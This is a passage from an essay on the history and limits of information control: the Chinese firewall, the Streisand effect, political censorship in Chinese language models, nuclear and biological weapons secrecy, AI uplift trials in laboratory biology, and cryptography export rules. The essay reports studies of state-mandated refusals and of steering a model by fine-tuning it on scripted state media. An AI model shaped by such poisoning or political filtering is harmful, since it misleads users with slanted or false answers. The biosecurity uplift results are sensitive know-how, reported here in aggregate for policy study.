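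Hobbs and Roberts collected about 419,000 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China during September and October. After the block, anyone still posting from the mainland needed a VPN or a similar tool. The researchers also had download rankings for iPhone apps, over two million tweets from the mainland, and counts of visits to Chinese-language Wikipedia pages.

In Hobbs and Roberts's sample, the number of people posting to Instagram each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53% found a way round the block. An app called VPN Express went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth overnight. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a discussion forum where, at one point that day, users were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million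 people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram. The estimate is rough because it depends on how many people use Instagram without tagging their location.

A VPN opens every blocked site at once. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the new users were not political, and nearly 80% of the accounts they followed first belonged to entertainers or athletes. But some also followed the *New York Times* in Chinese, and by their second day on Twitter the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Blocked Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views. Readers looked up the Hong Kong protests, but also the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, Chinese leaders and the list of websites blocked in China. People who had used a VPN for years would probably have read about these topics already.

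The protests alone probably don't explain the jump in mainland Twitter use. They began on 26 September, but the jump didn't come until the 29th. There was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where people had the most reason to follow the protests but Instagram still worked.

Some of the effect lasted. Hobbs and Roberts looked at Twitter users who discussed the death of the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo in Chinese in 2017. About three times as many of them as expected had joined in the week after the Instagram block. Since sign-ups had risen about sixfold, a typical new user was perhaps half as likely as other users to discuss his death, but there were enough new users to raise the total.

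The block may have been worth its drawbacks if the government wanted to slow the spread of tear-gas pictures for a few days, since it cut Instagram's audience by almost half. But it was a mistake if the government wanted to keep people from learning about Tiananmen. VPN users began to report more disruption that November, and the government strengthened the firewall in January 2015, possibly to undo some of the damage.

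### When a ban advertises what it bans

The Streisand effect is the idea that banning something draws attention to it. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, trace the name to the singer Barbra Streisand, who tried to restrict pictures of her home on a public website and caused far more people to look at them. Famous examples like this one are weak evidence of how often bans backfire, because people rarely hear about the attempts that succeeded.

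The Instagram block does not quite fit the definition, since fewer people used Instagram afterwards, while use of other forbidden material grew. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and attribute it to habit, since the people who stayed on Instagram had been getting the most likes and comments. They expect the effect when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and the government doesn't punish people for getting around the block.

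Google met only the last of these conditions. The government slowed its services for years before blocking them completely in 2014, and Baidu was available throughout. Roberts met no students in 2010 who had downloaded a VPN to keep using Google. This contrasts sharply with Instagram, but the two cases differ in both the speed of the block and the availability of substitutes, so we cannot tell from them which mattered more.

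The best measurement of the Streisand effect comes from the United States. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, compared library loans of banned books with loans of similar unbanned books. Loans of the banned books rose 12% on average, according to Popverse. The data cover 38 states and the most commonly banned titles, according to George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025). Those bans received the most publicity, so the average for all banned books may well be lower. An American ban also usually applies only to particular schools or libraries, so a curious reader can get the book elsewhere.

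Publicity had less effect in Beijing. Hundreds of students had a free VPN and received newsletters identifying sites the government was hiding, but they still didn't visit those sites. When some students in the experiment noticed in April 2016 that the firewall had blocked *The Economist*, they spent significantly more time reading it. A new ban seems to attract more attention than an old one, at least among people who can already get past it.

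A censor who wants to avoid all this has good reason to act gradually, offer a substitute and hide that anything is missing. Jansen and Martin list hiding censorship among the tactics censors use to reduce outrage.

### Restricted answers in Chinese language models

AI models make censorship easier to hide. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI companies to keep their models from producing content that threatens the socialist system or national unity. Companies must also register a service with the internet regulator before its public launch, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 registered services by November 2025. This resembles prior licensing, except that the state approves a model once instead of reading every text it produces.

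Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, three Chinese models often refused to answer: BaiChuan 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Ernie Bot 32%. The five non-Chinese models refused less than 3% of the time. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time, which suggests that the rules mattered, though ChatGLM also came from a more academic background. Chinese and foreign models differed much less on less sensitive questions, so poor technology cannot explain the whole gap.

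Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Readers who reach a blocked page can at least see that something is missing, but a user who believes this answer has no reason to download a VPN. Such answers are not always deliberate, because models also produce false statements on subjects that their training data barely covers.

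*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, giving models the same request several times and changing only the setting. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests about China than the same requests about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often to help organize people than to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research by Roberts and others, which found that Chinese censors concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action. General overcaution, which safety training can produce, would not explain why the country's name makes such a difference. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user sees a refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts.

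Flooding can also affect models whose developers have no connection with the Chinese state. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found text matching Chinese state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a public collection of training text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a small open-weight model further on 6,400 articles that the government had scripted. Almost 80% of the time, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the scripted articles did more than teach the model the style of Chinese news.

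All three studies tested models but did not follow their users, so they cannot show how many users accept a refusal or a false answer and how many then ask another model.

### The people whom friction does not stop

Of the 1,807 students in Chen and Yang's experiment, 331 (18%) had already bypassed the firewall before the researchers gave out free access. These students came from richer and better-connected families than the others. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes VPN users in general as mostly young and educated, with good English and an interest in international politics. A government can tolerate this, and may even find it useful, because the people who bypass the firewall are often the ones it wants to watch.

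The main problem with hazardous knowledge is the people who make the effort to get it. Friction deters the casually curious, and these studies mostly measure ordinary users. If one person in 10,000 were seriously looking for a way to cause mass harm, a random sample of 1,476 people would probably include none of them. The Instagram data cover far more people, but they show how many crossed the firewall and very little about what any one of them would have done to cross it.

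The obstacles in these studies were also tiny. Paying for a VPN or searching for a few minutes is far easier than acquiring the many chips that a large AI model needs, or the laboratory skill that a weapon might require. Larger obstacles could stop some determined people too, but the behaviour of students who would not spend a minute setting up a free VPN doesn't show how many.

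## Case histories of secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons

The governments and the few violent groups that wanted knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons were far more determined than the students in Beijing, and would spend years and large sums to get it. They also needed materials, factories and skilled workers, so secrecy was only one obstacle.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it. According to the research group AI Impacts, he offered the patent to the British War Office to keep secret, and the British had accepted it by 1936. Nobody yet knew how to start such a reaction, so the secrecy did not slow anyone's work. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and they published the discovery within weeks. Physicists everywhere could see that the next question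 was whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split further atoms. If it did, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb.

Szilard was in New York by then and wanted to keep the answer from Nazi Germany. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and suggested that they stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, who worked alongside Szilard at Columbia University, disliked secrecy and thought a bomb unlikely, but he went along with his colleagues in March. The Americans sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them.

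Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results because he doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet, and related American work was already out. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia group then let its own papers appear, since it gained nothing by withholding what the French had printed. That same week, German physicists wrote to two government departments about nuclear energy and explosives. The French results were probably one reason they wrote, though fission itself had been public since January.

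Szilard had more success in 1940, after war broke out. Fermi had found that graphite would work well in a reactor, and Szilard and the head of their department persuaded him not to publish the measurement. In June two physicists in California announced the first element heavier than uranium, and British scientists protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then set up a committee to which journal editors sent sensitive papers. It had no legal power, but authors agreed to wait, and several papers on plutonium from 1941 did not appear until 1946. The editors were a good control point because nearly all American physics papers passed through them and most authors now wanted the system to work.

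Fermi's graphite measurement is the best candidate for a secret that mattered. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, got a misleading result for graphite, and the German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi's figure had been published, it might have exposed the mistake. But some historians think German officials knew that purer graphite could work and decided it would cost too much. The project also never received the resources needed to build a bomb.

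The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned Katja Grace to check the story that Szilard foresaw the danger and reduced it, and announced her study in *New report* (2015). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes her finding as "at best limited or ambiguous success". Grace thought Szilard's campaign had probably helped create the later censorship and had made physicists more aware of what their research could do.

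### Flerov and the spies

The disappearance of fission papers from the journals was itself a clue that the research had become secret. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and saw that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

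Flerov could notice the gap because he knew the field well and because so many authors had stopped publishing at the same time. It is unclear how much his letter changed. Soviet spies had been sending British documents about the bomb since 1941, and the programme Stalin approved later in 1942 was small.

Spies in the American laboratories were a bigger problem. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall was a young American recruit. Both passed design information to the Soviet Union out of political conviction. Los Alamos had fences, guards and mail censors, but Fuchs and Hall were authorized to be there. Ord (2022) describes how Soviet spying undermined the bomb project's security.

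The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It did not save more because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants.

The United States also deliberately revealed a good deal. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. Days later the US Army published the Smyth Report, a general history of the bomb project, partly to show the project's scientists what they could and could not discuss. The Soviet state soon printed its own translation.

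### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Ordinary government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. On a literal reading of the Act, a citizen who has never seen a government document can break the law by telling a friend their own idea about how to make a nuclear weapon.

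The rule affected an exercise at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, now the Livermore weapons laboratory, that tested whether capable people with no weapons experience could design a bomb from open publications. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the exercise ran from May 1964 to April 1967 and involved three physicists with new doctorates, D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden. The laboratory had to give them security clearances even though their sources were public, because the law would treat whatever they worked out as Restricted Data. It also kept them apart from its other staff, in case an expert gave something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

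The physicists produced what the laboratory judged a "credible" design within three years. The National Security Archive (2025) reports the official conclusion that a government with limited resources could do the same. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) reports that when the Energy Department released part of the final report in 1995, it removed the entire bibliography of open publications the physicists had read. Anyone could find those publications in a library, but a list of the useful ones would have saved much of the work. Thomas James had seen the same value in the Catholic expurgation lists.

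The historian Alex Wellerstein is sceptical of the popular version of this story. On his blog, Restricted Data (2012), he points out that the physicists never built a bomb, and that a paper design is a small achievement compared with producing the nuclear material and assembling a device. Nobody tested the design, and the three had a weapons laboratory to carry out experiments for them. Still, the exercise shows that secrecy about basic design could not stop a government with a few good physicists from designing a bomb, since three people did so in under three years while also learning the subject.

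The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants to piece together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to print it to argue that nuclear secrecy prevented public debate. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly forbidding publication would restrict the magazine's freedom for a time, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

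The ban lasted six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found relevant weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in the subject, then wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

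The lawsuit probably helped the people it was meant to stop, because the government's claim in court that the article was dangerous gave readers a reason to trust an unknown writer's theory. They would otherwise have had little reason to. The higher courts never ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so it remains law. It is not clear that the article did any harm, since no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of it.

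### Why so few countries built the bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Secrecy about basic design ideas can't be the main reason so few countries have the weapons, because those ideas had leaked, been stolen and been worked out independently.

The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants that produced nuclear material and only about 4% on Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. The National Security Archive calls access to this material the most significant barrier to building a bomb. The plants are large, take years to build and need specialized equipment that few companies make. Satellites can often spot them, and suppliers can refuse to sell the equipment. Since 1970, most countries have accepted international inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation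 Treaty.

Libya's nuclear programme shows that information achieves little without the industry to use it. Libya bought equipment, plans and a weapon design from the nuclear smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken plans from a European uranium company in the 1970s. When Libya gave up the programme in 2003, it was still far from having a bomb.

Politics also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany had the industry to build a bomb but decided not to, often because they relied on American protection. If they had all wanted one, the technical barriers would look much weaker.

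### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge was another barrier, and that the world could lose it. They interviewed dozens of people from the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that theory and computer programs only approximate what a weapon does, so somebody has to judge when to trust the calculation. New designers learned that judgement over years of working beside experienced ones and seeing test results.

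MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes. Countries that built the bomb later knew it was possible, and some had spies or foreign help, yet most took longer than the original American project. If written information were enough, they should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons could in a sense become "uninvented". A future government could rebuild them, but it would have to repeat much of the work of inventing them.

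A later American failure supports them. Around 2000 the United States needed more of a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for some old warheads. It had last made the material in the 1980s. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

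But the agency did eventually succeed, and the wartime project also counts against the argument. In 1942 nobody had any experience of designing atomic bombs, and a team of excellent physicists and engineers acquired it within three years. Later programmes may have been slow for other reasons. Most had less money, and several spent years waiting for nuclear material, so they might have been just as slow with perfect instructions. A crude weapon also probably requires less judgement than the advanced ones that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees worked on. The need for tacit knowledge seems able to delay a well-funded state, but the length of that delay is hard to separate from the time spent obtaining material.

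### The influenza papers

The difficulty of producing fissile material has been the most important barrier to nuclear weapons, and biological weapons have no equivalent. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and a biological laboratory is much smaller and cheaper than a uranium plant and harder to recognize from outside. Containment therefore depends more on limiting the spread of information and skill.

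In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to learn whether it could start a pandemic and what changes health officials should watch for. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

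The US government asked its advisory board on biosecurity to review the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, the first time it had asked for such cuts. Scientists with a good reason to see the missing details would get them separately, much as a Catholic scholar could get a licence to read banned books.

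Nobody had a working system for doing that. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and trust hundreds of recipients not to pass the details on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that this was impractical and favoured full publication after a delay. By then, many people had also seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had presented his results at a conference.

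The board reversed itself in March after reading revised versions and hearing from the researchers. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Members who changed their minds said the new versions made the danger look smaller and showed more clearly how the research could help monitor wild viruses. The papers came out in May and June. Critics replied that the science had hardly changed and that the board had mainly given in to practical difficulties.

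The board acted after the work was finished, when all that remained to decide was who would read it. The US government later intervened earlier, through its own research grants. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review before funding. A grant-maker can refuse to fund an experiment before there is anything to leak, but it has no power over research that someone else pays for.

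### Programmes that had the instructions

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the weapons proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the best evidence that instructions alone are often not enough to make a biological weapon. It examines the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, partly through interviews with former weapons scientists.

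The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan is her most telling case. In the 1980s it received detailed written procedures for an anthrax weapon that another Soviet plant had already produced. It still needed years, and the help of experienced people from elsewhere, to make the weapon. The plant had money, equipment and trained scientists, and nobody was trying to stop it.

Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money too, and some members had scientific training. Its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s all failed, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley blames the failures on poor organization as well as lack of skill, because leaders interfered and members could not discuss problems freely. Secret programmes often divide their staff into groups that cannot talk to each other, and this internal secrecy stops people from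 learning.

These cases are few, and a secret programme's successes may be harder to discover than its failures. The Soviet and American programmes did eventually produce weapons. States also wanted reliable weapons in large amounts, while a terrorist might settle for much less.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, make a version of this last objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They say that writers treat very different skills as one barrier. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and cite in support the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each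 year in iGEM, a biological engineering contest.

But most of those students had teachers, and a person planning an attack could not openly ask one for help. If AI models can replace the teacher, Ouagrham-Gormley's cases may no longer be a good guide.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, an eight-week trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

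Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which of the available materials to use. The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus.

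Four people with AI managed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the main comparison could have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

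The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet group learned to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some skills that older writers called tacit may just have been hard to put into text, and anyone can now watch them on video.

The results surprised most experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions that 77 people made beforehand. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would finish. Virologists were the furthest off, expecting 40% and 30%, perhaps because people who have had a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn.

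Better models would help if the participants failed because the advice was wrong, but not much if the advice was good and their lab technique was poor. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to investigate which it was. It looks at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and then assemble them. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original paper counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show that most had failed in the physical lab work.

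The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces along with the right ones. Of the 60 people, 27 used wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded, which is a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

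The 41% probably overestimates what everyone would have achieved with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The reanalysis still weakens the trial as evidence for a lasting barrier, because at least half of the people who requested materials would have failed at this task regardless of their manual skill.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that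 non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment.

There is little evidence from real laboratories other than Active Site's. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The paper's count after a second attempt doesn't add up, because it reports one further success in the control group but gives a total of three.

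UK AISI reports that novices in its studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, and Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

So by mid-2025 AI supplied much of the planning knowledge but, at most, a moderate amount of the practical skill. That limit on practical skill may not last. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, but most of them could not have known how many failures came from bad advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials about every six months, and warns that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate AI's effect outside a study.

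The results may be wrong in either direction. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and its participants never had to combine the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while an attacker could take a year.

All of these laboratory trials used novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials that use experts, which will be harder to run. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, so a trial of novices may not measure how much AI would have helped such a group.

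## Patent secrecy orders and controls on cryptography

A weapons laboratory can vet its staff and require them to promise secrecy before they learn anything. Private inventors and university mathematicians have usually made the government no such promise, so American officials have tried to contain their work through patent law, export law and persuasion.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

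Anyone who wants a patent has to send the government a full description of the invention, which gave American officials a convenient way to control its disclosure. From 1940 the Patent Office showed applications with possible military value to the army and navy. If they feared publication, the office put the application on hold and sent the inventor a secrecy order. The inventor then could not disclose the invention or apply for a foreign patent without permission, and risked losing the American patent by disobeying. The government could use the invention in the meantime, and the inventor could claim payment for that use.

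The economist Daniel Gross studied the orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). The Patent Office issued about 11,000, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. Gross compared how firms' patenting changed after the orders in the technical classes where they had received them and in other classes.

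The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government wanted. But they also held back commercial use and reduced the number of later inventions that built on the secret ones. Firms shifted their patenting away from the classes where they had received orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders had ended. Falling military demand may explain part of the shift, because officials had picked inventions for their military value. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because electronics and synthetic materials boomed in the 1950s. The shift resembles the chilling effect among Venetian printers, except that the American government wanted these firms to keep inventing.

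Congress made the patent secrecy system permanent in 1951, and more than 5,000 orders are in force today. They would do little to contain AI training methods, because a company that treats its methods as trade secrets never describes them to the Patent Office.

### Warnings to academics

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical version, now called RSA.

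In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to the engineers' professional society. He said he was writing privately, and warned that publishing cryptography research could break the law on arms exports. MIT stopped distributing the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the legal risk. Hellman still took part in a conference that October, but he presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be harder to protect.

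The government also tried secrecy orders. In 1978 it sent one to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and another to the inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. Violating either order could mean prison. The recipients complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months. In 1987 it ordered three Israeli researchers to keep secret a method of proving one's identity that they had already presented at conferences, but the order lasted only weeks.

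Persuasion caused less trouble. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials proposed that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. Many authors did send papers, but the NSA seldom asked for changes, and the scheme fell out of use. Gregory Breit's committee had worked in 1940 because most physicists agreed that a war made secrecy necessary. Academic cryptographers in peacetime had no such consensus, and many thought the public needed good codes.

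By then the government's lead was shrinking. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had worked out public-key cryptography first. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, and Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997, but others had rediscovered them within four years of Cocks's work, which made the secrecy pointless.

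Designers at IBM kept another secret for much longer. By 1974 they knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept it to themselves after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it independently about sixteen years later. One likely reason it stayed secret longer is that very few people outside government were trying to break this kind of cipher in the 1970s.

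### Encryption as a munition

American law treated encryption software as a weapon, so a company needed a licence from the State Department to export it. In practice, the NSA decided which products companies could export. From 1992, it quickly approved mass-market software with secret keys of at most 40 bits (ones and zeros).

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in about thirteen days, and a hundred such computers can do it in about three hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long. In 1995 the French student Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 otherwise idle workstations. Companies could sell 128-bit products inside the United States.

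In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and gave it to friends who posted it online. It had no 40-bit limit, and people outside the United States had copies almost immediately. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

The export rules did not apply to printed books. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn got permission to export a cryptography textbook with computer code printed in the back, but the State Department refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published the PGP code as a book in 1995. In 1997 PGP's supporters carried a later version to Europe as more than 6,000 printed pages, and volunteers scanned the pages and corrected the errors until the program worked. The work was slow, but only one group had to do it before everyone else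 could download the result.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a method of encrypting messages using a type of function that the government did not control. Officials told him in 1993 that he needed an arms dealer's licence to publish the code. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication.

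The district court agreed with him that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials could delay a licence indefinitely, applied no clear standards and did not have to defend their refusals in court. It also stressed that much software expresses nothing and might not count as speech. Later that year the full court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The most famous precedent for treating code as speech is therefore not binding. Karn had lost a similar case over his floppy disk in 1996.

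The new rules of January 2000 let companies export most consumer encryption with keys of any length after a single government review, and let people publish source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein's lawsuit was one reason for the change. Another was that software companies had been lobbying Congress because they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Some of these products would have existed anyway, but the export rules gave foreign firms an advantage and appear to have displaced some production abroad.

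### Weak products and delay

The controls did not stop PGP, but they still had a wide effect because the few companies whose software most people used obeyed them. Even many Americans ended up with the weak version of Netscape, because they had to confirm their address before downloading the strong one. In 1996 Lotus agreed to give the NSA 24 bits of each 64-bit key in the international version of its office software, which left the agency only 40 bits to guess.

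The NSA wanted to be able to read most foreign communications and could tolerate some people using PGP. A leaky control was enough for that, and it probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by most of a decade. It was much less useful against a careful spy or criminal, who could find PGP in an afternoon.

The products that the American government had deliberately weakened for foreigners also outlasted the rules. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular still accepted a form of export-grade encryption. An attacker could trick a modern browser and such a site into using it, so fifteen years later the weakness endangered Americans too.

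### A secret of sixteen bytes

In 2007 a licensing body for the film industry demanded that websites remove a key for unscrambling HD DVD films. The key was 16 bytes long, or 32 characters in the usual notation. When the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained it, users posted it faster than the staff could remove it, and Digg gave up the same day. Other people printed the key on T-shirts, sang it and encoded it in the colours of a flag.

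The licensing body's better remedy was to change the key on new discs, but hackers published the new key within weeks. The industry had done better in court in an earlier case over a program that unscrambled DVDs, although the program remained easy to find. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but still banned a magazine from posting it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

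Small secrets are easy to repeat before anyone can stop them. Printing PGP's source code took 6,000 pages, and printing a terabyte of model weights would take hundreds of millions. That is far too much to memorize or put on a T-shirt, but it fits on a portable disk. A training method that an employee can explain in conversation is much more like the disc key.

### Could the US government classify AI research?

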